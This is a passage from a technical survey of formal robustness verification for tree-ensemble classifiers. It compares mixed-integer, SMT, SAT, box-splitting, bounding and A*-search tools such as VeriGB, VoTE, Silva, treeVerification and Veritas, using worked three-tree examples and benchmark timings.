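A branch-and-bound run that stops early still gives a lower bound on the distance and the best counterexample found so far. Kantchelian and colleagues needed this for a boosted model they had trained to resist attacks, because the search was still running after a day on a six-core machine. They then gave the solver a counterexample from a faster, approximate method as a starting point, and reported the best one it had after an hour. The distances reported for this model are therefore only upper bounds on r*.

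### Formulas for an SMT solver

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the formula true. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver also accepts arithmetic conditions such as x1 ≤ 0.55. To check robustness, a tool writes a formula that is true only for counterexamples. If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they contain a counterexample. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the point is robust.

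Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, took this approach with a tool called VeriGB, which uses the SMT solver Z3. Each leaf becomes a list of the conditions on its path together with its output. A tree is a choice between its leaves, and the model is the combination of all its trees. For the three-tree example at ε = 0.10, all five of these lines must hold:

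1. (x1 ≤ 0.55 and w1 = −2) or (x1 > 0.55 and w1 = 0.5)
2. (x1 ≤ 0.45 and w2 = 1.5) or (x1 > 0.45 and w2 = −1)
3. (x2 ≤ 0.58 and w3 = −0.5) or (0.58 < x2 ≤ 0.75 and w3 = 0.3)
4. 0.40 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.60 and 0.40 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.60
5. w1 + w2 + w3 > 0

Line 3 omits the third leaf of tree 3 because no input in the neighbourhood reaches it. VeriGB removes such leaves before it calls the solver, which shortens the formula without changing the answer.

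A solver can refute this formula in a few steps. If w1 were −2, the sum would be at most −2 + 1.5 + 0.3 = −0.2, which contradicts line 5, so w1 must be 0.5. That requires x1 > 0.55, which makes w2 equal to −1. The sum is then at most 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.2, which also contradicts line 5. These two cases cover all six reachable combinations of leaves.

With more than two classes, VeriGB checks the rival classes in parallel and stops as soon as one run finds a counterexample. It also handles regression models, which predict a number instead of a class. For these, the user chooses how far the output may move. In a test on house prices, Einziger and colleagues allowed floor areas to change by 160 square feet and checked whether the predicted price could change by $100,000.

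### Explaining why a point is robust

A counterexample shows exactly how a prediction can change, but a proof of robustness alone doesn't explain why the prediction stays the same. *VARF* (2020) describes an SMT-based tool for random forests that explains this using a minimal unsatisfiable core, a set of conditions that contradict each other but would stop doing so if any one were removed.

*MUC-driven Feature Importance Measurement and Adversarial Analysis for Random Forest* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with four conditions: x > 1, y < 0, y > x and y > −3. The first three cannot all hold, but any two of them can, so these three form a core. The fourth condition plays no part in the contradiction.

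In the three-tree example at ε = 0.10, one can treat the trees as fixed and look for a core among the limits of the neighbourhood. The only core is x2 ≤ 0.60, which keeps the sum negative whatever the value of x1, so the upper limit on x2 alone makes the point robust. VARF uses this kind of reasoning to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's robustness around a sample.

A formula can have several cores, which makes them harder to interpret. Suppose the question is why the model assigns the single point (0.50, 0.50) to the negative class. In the example, x1 = 0.50 is a core because every box in the middle column has a negative sum, and x2 = 0.50 is another because every box in the bottom row does too. Ma and colleagues ask for only one core to save time. Here, they would identify one feature as the reason for the prediction and leave out another that explains it equally well.

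Ma and colleagues also use cores to guide the search for counterexamples. The search starts with every feature fixed and widens the limits only for features in the current core. Features that a person cannot alter, such as age, stay fixed throughout. With steps of 0.10, the search in the example might first widen x1 to ±0.10. The only remaining core is then x2, so the search widens x2 three times, to ±0.30, before it finds a counterexample. This region may not contain the counterexample that is nearest when both features have the same limits, so Ma and colleagues then run an approximate search for closer points.

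### Counting votes with a SAT solver

In some forests, each tree votes for a class. A verifier for such a forest only has to count votes, so it needs no arithmetic on leaf values. *Model-Centric Verification of Artificial Intelligence* (Gisolfi, 2022) describes the Tree Ensemble Accreditor, which expresses the whole problem in true-or-false variables and uses the SAT solver CaDiCaL.

As in the mixed-integer program, there is a variable for each threshold test, and extra conditions keep tests on the same feature consistent. Others record which nodes the input reaches and how each tree votes. The remaining step is to count the votes using logic alone. Let S(j, m) mean that at least j of the first m trees vote for a given class. Then S(j, m) is true in exactly two cases:

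- S(j, m − 1) is already true, so the vote of tree m does not matter.
- S(j − 1, m − 1) is true and tree m also votes for the class.

The number of these variables grows with the square of the number of trees, and each class needs its own set. The method cannot handle ordinary boosted models, because their trees contribute different amounts to a sum.

The three-tree example shows why this restriction matters. Suppose each tree votes for the sign of its output instead of adding the output to a total. At (0.50, 0.50) all three trees vote for the negative class. At (0.60, 0.60) the outputs are +0.5, −1 and +0.3, so the vote is two to one for the positive class. The voting model is therefore not robust at ε = 0.10, although the original model is.

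When the solver finds a counterexample, its solution describes a box rather than a single point. In the voting example, the box is x1 > 0.55 and 0.58 < x2 ≤ 0.75. Most of this box lies outside the neighbourhood because the formula refers only to thresholds, not to ε. The tool must therefore restrict the box to the part where neither feature exceeds 0.60. To list every violating region, one can add a condition that excludes the solution just found and rerun the solver, repeating this until no solution remains.

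The user can set a different limit for each feature, which is useful when features have different units. The tool can also search for the largest robust neighbourhood by scaling all the limits together. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver can produce a proof that a separate program can check, so users do not have to trust the solver.

Gisolfi says that, to his knowledge, this is the first SAT encoding of voting tree ensembles, but *On Explaining Random Forests with SAT* (2021) had applied SAT to random forests a year earlier, to find a minimal set of feature values that is sufficient for a prediction. In the three-tree example, x1 = 0.50 alone is such a set, and so is x2 = 0.50.

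### Splitting the neighbourhood into boxes

VoTE and Silva work directly with boxes, so they do not need a general-purpose solver. The first version of VoTE, by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, combined leaves one tree at a time and dropped empty overlaps, much like the merging procedure in the previous section. This is exact but slow, because every non-empty combination of leaves needs its own check.

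Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, later added a way to stop early. For a given region, VoTE finds the lowest and highest output of each tree and adds them up. The resulting range contains every output that the region can produce, and possibly some that it cannot. The tool then returns one of three results:

- **Pass:** every output in the range gives the right class.
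- **Fail:** no output in the range gives the right class.
- **Unsure:** the range contains both kinds of output.

If the result is Unsure, VoTE picks a tree, splits the region along the boundaries of its leaves, and repeats the check on each piece with the remaining trees. For the three-tree example at ε = 0.10, x2 runs from 0.40 to 0.60 throughout, and the search looks like this:

| Range of x1 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum | Result |
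|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | −2 to +0.5 | −1 to +1.5 | −0.5 to +0.3 | −3.5 to +2.3 | Unsure |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | −2 | −1 to +1.5 | −0.5 to +0.3 | −3.5 to −0.2 | Pass |
| above 0.55, to 0.60 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 to +0.3 | −1.0 to −0.2 | Pass |

The first range includes a total of +2.3, which no input can produce. Splitting the region at 0.55 removes this total because the highest outputs of trees 1 and 2 fall in different pieces. Both pieces pass, so the point is robust, and VoTE doesn't need to split along trees 2 or 3.

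At ε = 0.30 the search has to go deeper. The original VoTE paper recommends entering the smaller piece first, to find empty regions early. After the split at 0.55, the smaller piece has x1 above 0.55, and the sum there ranges from −1.0 to +0.5. Tree 2 gives −1 everywhere in this piece, so it does not narrow the range. Tree 3 then cuts off a thin strip with x2 above 0.75. The sum in that strip is exactly +0.5, so the search ends with Fail.

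Given enough time, VoTE always reaches an answer, because once it has split a region along every tree, the output is a single value and the result can no longer be Unsure. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also prove that their ranges are sound if the final processing step is monotonic, meaning that higher sums never lead to lower outputs. They count softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities, as monotonic, but raising one class's score lowers the other classes' probabilities. For example, if two classes both score 0, each has a probability of 0.5, and raising the second score to 1 lowers the first class's probability to about 0.27. A robustness check can avoid this problem by comparing the scores directly, since softmax never changes which class comes first.

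Silva, the tool by Ranzato and Zanella, follows a similar procedure but derives it from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing programs by running them on descriptions of whole sets of values. The kind of description is called an abstract domain. Silva uses boxes, which describe one-feature tests exactly. The theory also covers trees that compare two features, with tests such as x1 − x2 ≤ 3, but these need a richer domain such as octagons, which can have diagonal sides.

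For each box, Silva computes a range of scores for every class and removes the classes that cannot win. In one of Ranzato and Zanella's examples, four classes have scores of 4 to 6, 0 to 2, 5 to 7 and 1 to 4. The third class always scores at least 5, so the second and fourth cannot win, but the first still can. Silva accepts a box if only the original class remains and reports a violation if the original class has been removed. Otherwise, it splits the box. It starts with the boxes that look most likely to contain a counterexample, which saves time only if a counterexample exists.

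Ranzato and Zanella prove that this procedure is complete if the abstract domain describes both the tests and the neighbourhood exactly. Boxes meet this condition for L∞. Under L1, the neighbourhood of a point with two features is a diamond, and a box drawn around the diamond also contains points outside it. A proof of robustness for the whole box still holds for the diamond, but a counterexample might lie in a corner of the box, where the change is larger than the user allowed.

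The two tools also differ in how much memory they use. Silva keeps its current collection of boxes in memory, which can become very large. VoTE finishes one region before it moves to the next, so its memory use grows only in proportion to the number of trees, according to *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*. This low memory use makes it practical to check many test points in parallel.

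### What each tool accepts and returns

All five methods in the table are sound and complete by design, apart from the numerical problems described below.

| Method | Models | Allowed changes | Result if not robust | Result at a time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | Sums or averages of trees, two classes | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | Nearest counterexample | Best counterexample so far |
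| VeriGB | Boosted classifiers and regression models | L∞; also linear norms such as L1 | One counterexample | Timeout, counted separately |
| Tree Ensemble Accreditor | Voting forests | A separate limit for each feature | A box of counterexamples | Best result so far, when searching for the largest robust neighbourhood |
| VoTE | Random forests and boosted trees | L∞ | A region, according to its developers | Unsolved |
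| Silva | Random forests (votes or averages) and boosted trees | L∞ | A box of counterexamples | Undecided, shown as a margin |

Sources disagree about whether VoTE returns counterexamples. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani write that it stops at the first failure and provides the region and its output as a counterexample, while Ranzato and Zanella write that it does not output counterexamples. In the later formal description, the algorithm returns only true or false, although the search has to identify a failing region before it can return false.

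Time limits also affect how to read the published percentages. VeriGB stops after ten minutes per input and reports the share of timeouts in a separate column. Ranzato and Zanella include undecided inputs as a margin. For one forest of 50 trees and a limit of one second per image, they give a stability of 43.1% ± 1.5%. Silva left 3% of the images undecided, so the true value must lie between 41.6% and 44.6%. This margin does not include sampling error, and a longer time limit could shrink it to zero.

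### Where exact answers can go wrong

The proofs behind these tools apply to a mathematical description of the model, but the software that makes the real predictions rounds its numbers, and so do some of the solvers. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the prediction because a tree's output jumps at its thresholds.

Mixed-integer solvers treat a constraint as satisfied if it holds to within a small tolerance, and they cannot express strict inequalities such as x2 > 0.75. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore move an input 0.0001 past any threshold it has to cross, which gives a counterexample with x2 = 0.7501 in the three-tree example. If another tree had a threshold at 0.75005, the input would cross that one too, and the model's output might differ from the one the solver calculated. Their condition for a changed class has a similar problem, because a sum of exactly zero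 satisfies it even though their classification rule assigns that sum to the negative class.

SMT solvers can express strict inequalities, but the tool has to choose correctly between strict and non-strict ones. Einziger and colleagues define the neighbourhood as all points less than ε away, but their formula also includes points exactly ε away. For an input with x1 = 0.50 and a test x1 ≤ 0.45, the two versions differ at ε = 0.05, because only the formula includes the value 0.45. VeriGB's parallel search also requires the rival class to score strictly higher than the original class. If the scores are equal and the model resolves ties in favour of the rival, the search misses a change of class.

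If a threshold lies exactly at the upper edge of the neighbourhood, Gisolfi's encoding, as printed, also allows the box just beyond it. The solver may then return a box that shares no point with the neighbourhood.

The real model also stores its numbers with limited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits, and the closest one to 0.55 is roughly 0.550000012. An input of 0.550000005 is above 0.55, so a solver that uses exact numbers sends it to the right, while software that stores the threshold in 32 bits sends it to the left.

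Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives a slightly different result from adding 0.1 to the sum of 0.2 and 0.3. With hundreds of trees, such differences could decide a near tie. The first version of VoTE therefore used 32-bit numbers, as the libraries scikit-learn and CatBoost did, and followed their order of calculation, adding up the trees' outputs before dividing by the number of trees. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that other libraries may use 64-bit numbers or divide each tree's output first, and that the verifier would then have to do the same.

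Converting a model from one file format to another can also introduce errors. Ranzato and Zanella compared Silva with VoTE and found that the robustness rates differed by up to 3.6 percentage points. They could not explain the gap, but they had trained a separate set of models for the comparison. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* repeated the comparison with identical models. Silva's files store leaf values as 32-bit integers and VoTE's store them as 64-bit floating-point numbers, so the researchers converted each model to VoTE's format and back to check that nothing had changed. They also made both tools scale the leaf values in the same way. Whenever the two tools then solved the same number of images, they reported the same number of robust ones.

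With any tool, it is worth running each counterexample through the original model, as Zaro did with the intrusion detectors. If the prediction stays the same, the tool's description of the model was slightly wrong at the counterexample, and it is still unknown whether the model is robust around the test point.

A false proof of robustness is harder to notice because it provides no point to test. A checkable proof from a SAT solver confirms that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the model correctly. A second tool with its own encoding can reveal some of these errors, and so can an ordinary attack, since one real counterexample refutes the proof.

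## Tools that give bounds or search heuristically

Exact tools sometimes run out of time before they reach an answer. Other tools are faster but give weaker results. Some bound how much the ensemble's output can change within the neighbourhood, which is often enough to prove robustness. Others try the most promising combinations of leaves first, and can report the best bound and counterexample found when time runs out.

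### The multi-level method

Chen and colleagues compute such a limit with a tool called treeVerification. Suppose the model assigns a test point to the negative class. The tool looks for an upper bound on the sum that any input in the neighbourhood can reach. If the bound is below zero, no counterexample exists. The method works as follows:

1. Discard every leaf whose box lies outside the neighbourhood.
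2. Divide the trees into small groups, for example of two, three or four trees.
3. In each group, list all combinations of overlapping leaves, with one leaf from each tree. Treat each combination as a single leaf. Its box is the region where the leaves overlap, and its value is the sum of their values.
4. Take the highest value in each group and add these up. The total is the upper bound.
5. To improve the bound, treat each group as one tree and repeat from step 2.

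The search can stop after any round, because the total in step 4 is always a valid upper bound. The bound may be too high, since the worst combinations in two groups may require different inputs. Each round of merging rules out some of these incompatible combinations. Once all the trees are in one group, the bound is exact.

For the three-tree example at ε = 0.10 around (0.50, 0.50), adding the worst case of each tree gives 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.3 = +2.3. This proves nothing. If the tool first groups trees 1 and 2, it finds three combinations:

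| Range of x1 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.45 | −2 | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| above 0.45, to 0.55 | −2 | −1 | −3.0 |
| above 0.55, to 0.60 | +0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The highest sum in the group is −0.5. Adding tree 3's worst case of +0.3 gives −0.2, so the point is robust, and the tool established this without combining all three trees.

The bound depends on which trees are grouped together. Trees 1 and 3 test different features, so all of their leaves overlap. Grouping them would rule out no combinations of leaves, and the bound would stay at +2.3 until the next round. The published algorithm groups trees in the order they appear in the model, so this order can affect how soon a proof succeeds.

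Chen and colleagues also describe a more careful way to add up the groups. The program finds the path with the highest total from the first group to the last, where each step must join two overlapping boxes, rather than taking each group's highest value separately. In the example, this gives −0.2 without any merging if the trees are in the order 1, 2, 3. In the order 1, 3, 2 it gives +2.3 again, because the program never checks directly whether the boxes from trees 1 and 2 overlap. This option usually tightened the bounds slightly in the experiments, but it could be slow. On the HIGGS particle-physics model, it raised the average bound from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and the time per point from 1.29 to 22.1 seconds.

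### From a yes-or-no check to a distance

The multi-level method checks one value of ε at a time. To find a lower bound on r*, treeVerification runs a ten-step binary search, trying a larger ε after each proof and a smaller one after each failure. In the three-tree example, adding up the separate worst cases proves robustness only up to ε = 0.05. Grouping trees 1 and 2 extends this to 0.25, the exact value of r*.

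On nine boosted models with ordinary training, the average lower bound was between 66% and 100% of the average r*. For the slowest models, Chen and colleagues computed r* for only 50 points instead of 500, so their percentages are less precise. For a model of 1,000 trees trained to resist small changes to the handwritten digits 2 and 6, one round with groups of four was enough to give an average bound of 0.308, compared with an exact value of 0.313.

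Letting the integer variables in the mixed-integer program take fractional values also gives a lower bound, but a much looser one. For an ordinary model of the same two digits, this bound averaged 0.016, while the multi-level method's bound was 0.046 and the exact value was 0.057.

The multi-level method accepts any box as its search region, so Chen and colleagues also use it to find features that cannot change a prediction on their own. They let one feature take any value and hold the others fixed. At (0.50, 0.50) in the three-tree example, neither feature can change the prediction alone, but changing both can. Features that are harmless individually may therefore not be harmless together.

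The ability to stop at any time is less useful than it may appear. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) points out that merging M trees in pairs takes only about log2(M) rounds, and that the computation needed grows steeply with each round. In a test on ten random points from a forest cover dataset, two rounds took 0.43 seconds per point on average and three took 11 seconds, so a user with five seconds per point has no setting that uses the extra time. With four rounds, the program ran out of its 8 GB of memory.

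### What an unproved point means

If the multi-level method stops with a bound above zero, it has not proved the test point robust. There may be a counterexample, or the bound may be too loose. In the three-tree example, the point is robust even though the initial bound, +2.3, is well above zero.

This affects how to read the figures that researchers report. Wang and colleagues use verified error, which is 100% minus the verified accuracy. It includes three kinds of test point:

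- points that the model misclassifies without any change
- correctly classified points that have a counterexample
- correctly classified points that are robust but that the tool could not prove robust

Suppose a model misclassifies 40 of 1,000 test points, and the tool proves robustness for 900 of the others but finds no counterexamples for the remaining 60. The verified error is 10%, but the true share of points that are misclassified or can become misclassified is between 4% and 10%. Reporting the 60 unproved points as violations would be a mistake, because the model may be robust at those points even though the tool couldn't prove it.

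Chen and colleagues give a real example of such a gap. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier to resist small changes, and it classified 98.0% of test images correctly. At ε = 0.2, its verified accuracy was 78%. About 20% of the images were therefore classified correctly but not proved robust, and we cannot tell from these figures alone how many of them have a counterexample.

In principle, treeVerification could produce counterexamples by merging all the trees into one group, because every remaining combination would then describe a real box. Devos and colleagues note that it can give a full solution only in this case, which it rarely reaches on large models. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues used it to compute lower bounds and relied on other methods for the attacks and exact distances.

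The same research group offers a separate program that finds counterexamples with mixed-integer programming. According to Ecosyste.ms' *robusttrees*, a copy of the program's documentation in an index of open-source software, the program handles multiple classes by searching for a change to each class other than the predicted one. The documentation warns that some of the program's counterexamples fail when run through XGBoost. The program reads thresholds from a text file with limited precision, and a counterexample may cross a threshold by less than the rounding error.

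If a tool has not proved that a point is robust, a user can try to settle the question with an exact tool or an attack. Only a concrete input that changes the original model's prediction confirms a violation.

### Bounds for other norms

Under norms other than L∞, overlapping leaves may each be within reach although their common region is not. Wang and colleagues therefore extend the multi-level method by adding a distance check to every merge:

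1. Find the box where the leaves overlap.
2. For each feature, find the gap between the test point and the box's interval.
3. Combine the gaps using the chosen norm, for example by adding them up for L1.
4. Discard the combination if the result is greater than ε.

Each check takes time proportional to the number of features. In the three-tree example, the nearest counterexamples under L1 change x1 by 0.05 and x2 by 0.25, so they are 0.30 away. If the limit is 0.28, each leaf is within reach on its own. Grouping trees 1 and 2 gives a highest sum of −0.5, and tree 3 can add +1, so the bound is +0.5 and the point's robustness is unproved. Merging all three trees shows that the leaf combinations that would change the prediction are 0.30 away, so the program discards them. The highest remaining sum is −0.2, which proves the point robust.

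The first attempt fails because the method lets each group use the whole limit of 0.28, while a real change has to divide it between the features. The bounds under L1 and L2 are therefore looser than they would be if the groups shared the limit, and within this method only more merging can tighten them.

Wang and colleagues tested the L1 version on five datasets, using boosted models with 20 trees. On four of them, the verified error was identical to that of an exact method. On the fifth, which covers the digits 2 and 6, it was 8.80% compared with 8.60%, so two in every 1,000 test points were robust but unproved. This was an easy setting, though, because merging in groups of three twice left only three groups. Models with hundreds of trees would have many more groups, each allowed the full limit.

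For stumps, Wang and colleagues instead use a program that goes through the features one by one and fills in a table. Each entry is the lowest output the model can reach if the first j features share a given amount of change. To fill in the next column, the program tries every way of dividing the change between the new feature and the earlier ones.

The amounts can be any real number, so the program rounds them to multiples of a small step ν. It rounds in the attacker's favour to keep the result sound. With ν = 0.01, a change of 0.034 has the effect of a change of 0.04 but counts as only 0.03 towards the limit. Every feature can therefore move by up to ν without using any of the limit. If ν were too large, this could loosen the bound considerably on data with hundreds of features, but the effect was small in the experiments. For the digits 2 and 6, with 784 features and a step of 0.005, the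 verified error was 9.69% and the exact error was 9.64%.

Ensembles of stumps can be verified exactly under L0, where an attacker may change a few features by any amount. The program calculates how far changing each feature alone can push the output toward the wrong label, sorts these effects, and adds up the largest. Because this method is complete, its verified error includes no undecided points. When Wang and colleagues allowed a change to one feature, the verified error was 26.43% for the digits 2 and 6 and 100% for a diabetes dataset. Every diabetes test point was therefore either already misclassified or could be misclassified after a change to a single feature.

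### Veritas

Devos and colleagues designed Veritas to make progress in much smaller steps than the multi-level method. It builds up combinations one leaf at a time and always continues with the most promising one. For a test point in the negative class, this is the combination with the highest score. The score has two parts:

- the sum of the leaves chosen so far
- for each remaining tree, the highest leaf value that is still compatible with those leaves

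The score of a partial combination may be too high but is never too low, because it includes the highest value that each open tree could contribute. This guarantees that the first complete combination the search method, A*, selects has the highest possible sum.

In the three-tree example at ε = 0.10, the initial score is +2.3. Choosing a leaf from tree 1 gives two partial combinations:

- With the −2 leaf, x1 is at most 0.55. Trees 2 and 3 can add at most 1.5 + 0.3, so the score is −0.2.
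- With the +0.5 leaf, x1 is above 0.55. Trees 2 and 3 can add at most −1 + 0.3, so the score is again −0.2.

Every combination continues from one of these two, so no input can reach a sum above −0.2. This proves after a single step that the point is robust.

At ε = 0.30, the initial score is +3.0, and both choices for tree 1 lower it to +0.5. Suppose Veritas continues with the leaf whose value is +0.5. Tree 2 then has to give −1, and tree 3 can give +1, which completes the combination with a sum of +0.5. Any point in both its box and the neighbourhood, such as (0.60, 0.76), is a counterexample.

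During the search, Veritas keeps two bounds on the highest sum in the neighbourhood. The upper bound is the best score among the combinations it has not yet explored, and the lower bound is the sum of the best complete combination it has found. The point is robust if the upper bound falls below zero, and there is a counterexample if the lower bound rises above zero. If time runs out first, the point's robustness is unproved, but the two bounds show how much uncertainty is left.

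Pure A* may take a long time to complete a combination, because it keeps returning to shorter ones with slightly higher scores. Veritas therefore also runs a version that multiplies the second part of the score by a weight w between 0 and 1, which favours combinations with more leaves already chosen. The first solution found may not be the best, but if all leaf values are at least zero, the best possible sum is at most the sum found divided by w. Adding a constant to each tree's leaves and subtracting it again at the end can meet this condition. Veritas raises w step by step as it finds solutions.

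Veritas maximises the model's output within a fixed distance, so the counterexample it finds is usually not the nearest one. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* compares altered images of digits from Veritas and from the mixed-integer method of Kantchelian and colleagues. The mixed-integer images look more like the originals, while the Veritas images make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

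Veritas can also give a lower bound on r* by repeating its search at different distances. On seven datasets, Devos and colleagues found that its average bound was between 85.5% and 99.5% of the exact value, while the multi-level method's was between 46.3% and 91.7% on the same models. The multi-level method's lowest result, 46.3%, was on HIGGS, where Chen and colleagues had measured 79%. The two papers used the same number and depth of trees but trained their models separately, so these two figures aren't strictly comparable.

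Mixed-integer solvers also keep an upper and a lower bound while they run, but in the experiments by Devos and colleagues, these bounds stayed far apart until just before the end. The solver's runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one as soon as the lower bound reached 80% of the upper one would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas, by contrast, gave an answer within 20% of the exact value 82% of the time.

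Veritas can handle questions other than local robustness because the user can set conditions on the input and choose what to maximise. It can also compare two inputs, for example two people who differ only in a protected attribute such as sex. In one test, Devos and colleagues searched for football shots from outside the penalty area that a model rated most likely to score. Some of the results were close to the corner flags, where scoring is very difficult. The training data had only 11 shots from there, but 8 of them were goals. The people who labelled the data probably recorded most kicks from the corner as passes, and called them shots only when they led to a goal or a save.

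### More than two classes

Tools for two classes can handle several classes by comparing them in pairs. Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024) prove in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles* that pairwise comparison can fail when checking whether a small change can produce one particular class. For example, an attacker might want a model to read a digit specifically as a 9, rather than as any wrong digit.

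Their example is a random forest with three trees and three classes, which uses a person's age, height and body mass index (BMI). The question is whether any input gets class 0. Comparing classes in pairs gives two searches, and both succeed:

| Age | Height | BMI | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 175 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 18 |
| 32 | 201 | 20 | 16 | 20 | 8 |

For the first person, class 0 scores higher than class 1, but class 2 scores highest. For the second, class 0 scores higher than class 2, but class 1 scores highest. No input is assigned class 0, because class 0 can score higher than class 1 only if the height is below 200, and higher than class 2 only if the height is at least 200.

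The correction is to consider all the classes in a single search. If s0(x) is the score of the target class and sc(x) is the score of another class c, the search has to find

max over x of [ s0(x) − max over c of sc(x) ].

If the result is positive, some input in the neighbourhood gets the target class. If it is negative, none does.

Devos and colleagues solve this by changing the score that guides Veritas. For each partial combination, Veritas computes the highest score the target class can still reach and the lowest score each other class can still have. It then subtracts the largest of these lowest scores from the target's highest score. A negative result rules out the whole partial combination, because at least one other class must score higher than the target.

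In the example, it is enough to split the inputs according to the leaves of the second tree:

| Region | Highest score, class 0 | Lowest score, class 1 | Lowest score, class 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height below 200 | 15 | 6 | 18 | −3 |
| Height at least 200, age below 50 | 16 | 20 | 8 | −4 |
| Height at least 200, age at least 50 | 18 | 19 | 13 | −1 |

All three differences are negative, so the forest never predicts class 0.

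To see how often the problem occurs, Devos and colleagues took correctly classified points from seven datasets and tried to change each one to every other class, which gave 136,000 cases. They kept the models small enough for every search to finish, with at most 40 trees in a forest and at most 20 per class in a boosted model. In some cases, every pairwise search succeeded but none of the inputs found belonged to the target class, so the pairwise method could not tell whether a solution existed. On six real datasets, this happened in 7% to 30% of cases for boosted trees and in 9% to 27% for random forests.

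In their introduction, Devos and colleagues call these cases incorrect results of robustness checks. This overstates the problem, because their results section labels the cases inconclusive and many of them did have a solution. A tool that took success in every pair as proof of a solution would have been wrong only in the cases without one, which were 0% to 16% of all cases for boosted trees and 2% to 21% for random forests.

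More importantly, the problem does not affect ordinary local robustness, where a change to any other class counts as a violation. Here s0 is the score of the original class, and the search looks for the smallest lead it can have over any rival:

min over x of min over c of [ s0(x) − sc(x) ].

The order of the two minimums, over inputs and over rival classes, makes no difference, so one can search for the worst input separately for each rival and take the smallest result, as Chen and colleagues do. If one rival can beat the original class somewhere in the neighbourhood, the prediction changes there, even if a third class wins. When the search is for a particular target class, it has to find the input where the target does best against its strongest rival, which combines a maximum with a minimum. Their order matters because the best input against one rival may be a bad one against another.

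Devos and colleagues also give a version of their method for ordinary robustness that needs one search instead of one for each rival class. This is not necessarily faster, because for boosted trees the single search has to include the trees of every class, whereas a pairwise search needs only two sets of trees.

### Checking many points with fewer features

A robustness study may check thousands of test points on the same model, and the tools described so far start from scratch for each one. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* uses earlier results to speed up later searches, based on the observation that counterexamples for a given model tend to change the same few features. Among 10,000 counterexamples for a model of handwritten digits, fewer than a tenth of the features were changed in more than 5% of them. The same was true for a web spam detection model.

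The method first searches for counterexamples around 100 test points in the normal way and counts how often each feature changes. It then searches around another 100 points, changing only the 5% of features that changed most often. If this restricted search misses counterexamples for more than 15 of these points, the method expands the selection to 10% of the features, then to 20%, 30% and finally 40%. The threshold of 15 allows for chance, so that passing the test gives at least 90% confidence that the true rate of missed cases is below 25%.

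For each later test point, the program holds all other features at their original values. Many splits in the trees then have a fixed outcome, so the program can remove them and the branches the input can no longer reach. It then passes the smaller ensemble to Veritas or to the mixed-integer method.

A counterexample for the smaller ensemble is also a counterexample for the full one, because the removed branches do not affect either prediction. However, the full ensemble can have counterexamples that the smaller one lacks. In the three-tree example at ε = 0.30, if only x1 may change and x2 stays at 0.50, the sum never exceeds −1.0, so the restricted search finds no counterexample. The full model still has one at (0.60, 0.76).

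The paper tests two ways of using the smaller ensemble. The pruned version searches only the smaller ensemble. The mixed version also searches the full ensemble whenever the restricted search finds nothing or times out, so it finds a counterexample whenever the full search would.

Tests on ten datasets, with both random forests and boosted trees, gave the following results:

| | Pruned version | Mixed version |
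|---|---|---|
| Average speed-up | 7.7 times | about 2.8 times |
| Range of speed-ups | 1.6 to 35.9 times | 1.0 to 7.2 times |
| Wrongly finds no counterexample | 6.4% of searches on average, 11.8% at most | Never, if the full search finds one |

The paper's headline speed-ups, up to 35 times and 7.7 times on average, are for the pruned version. The average for the mixed version comes from the individual speed-ups in the paper. Some random forest speed-ups are also uncertain because the full search did not finish all the points within six hours.

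The rate of missed cases excludes searches that timed out. With the mixed-integer method on random forests for HIGGS, the pruned version missed a counterexample in only 1.4% of searches, but another 69.6% reached the one-second limit. The mixed version had to repeat most of the searches on the full ensemble and saved almost no time.

Missing a few cases matters little to someone who needs many counterexamples, for instance to add them to the training data. The pruned version is unsuitable for measuring the share of robust points because it would count the missed cases as robust. The mixed version gives the same share as the full search if the full search finishes. Neither version is reliable for measuring r*, since the nearest counterexample may involve a feature outside the selection. In that case, the distance to the counterexample found is only an upper bound on r*, even with an exact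 solver.

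## Benchmark experiments on speed and robustness

Published running times for verification tools are hard to compare because the tools solve different problems. Finding r* usually takes longer than checking a single ε, and an exact answer takes longer than a lower bound. Robustness percentages are also hard to compare, because they depend on ε, the scale of the features and how the researchers trained their models.

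### Lower bounds and exact distances

In 2019, Chen and colleagues timed treeVerification against the mixed-integer method on nine datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. They used Intel Xeon Platinum 8160 processors and 500 test points per dataset, except for the mixed-integer method on the slowest models, where they used 50. The table shows the time per test point for six of their boosted models.

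| Model | Trees | Mixed-integer method | treeVerification | Speed-up | Bound as a share of r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary | 20 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s | 3.4 | 86% |
| Webspam, ordinary | 100 | 47.2 s | 0.40 s | 117 | 66% |
| MNIST, ordinary | 200 | 367 s | 5.1 s | 71 | 100% |
| MNIST, robustly trained | 200 | 615 s | 12.6 s | 49 | 96% |
| Fashion-MNIST, robustly trained | 200 | 41 min | 18.0 s | 137 | 78% |
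| HIGGS, ordinary | 300 | 68 min | 1.3 s | 3,163 | 79% |

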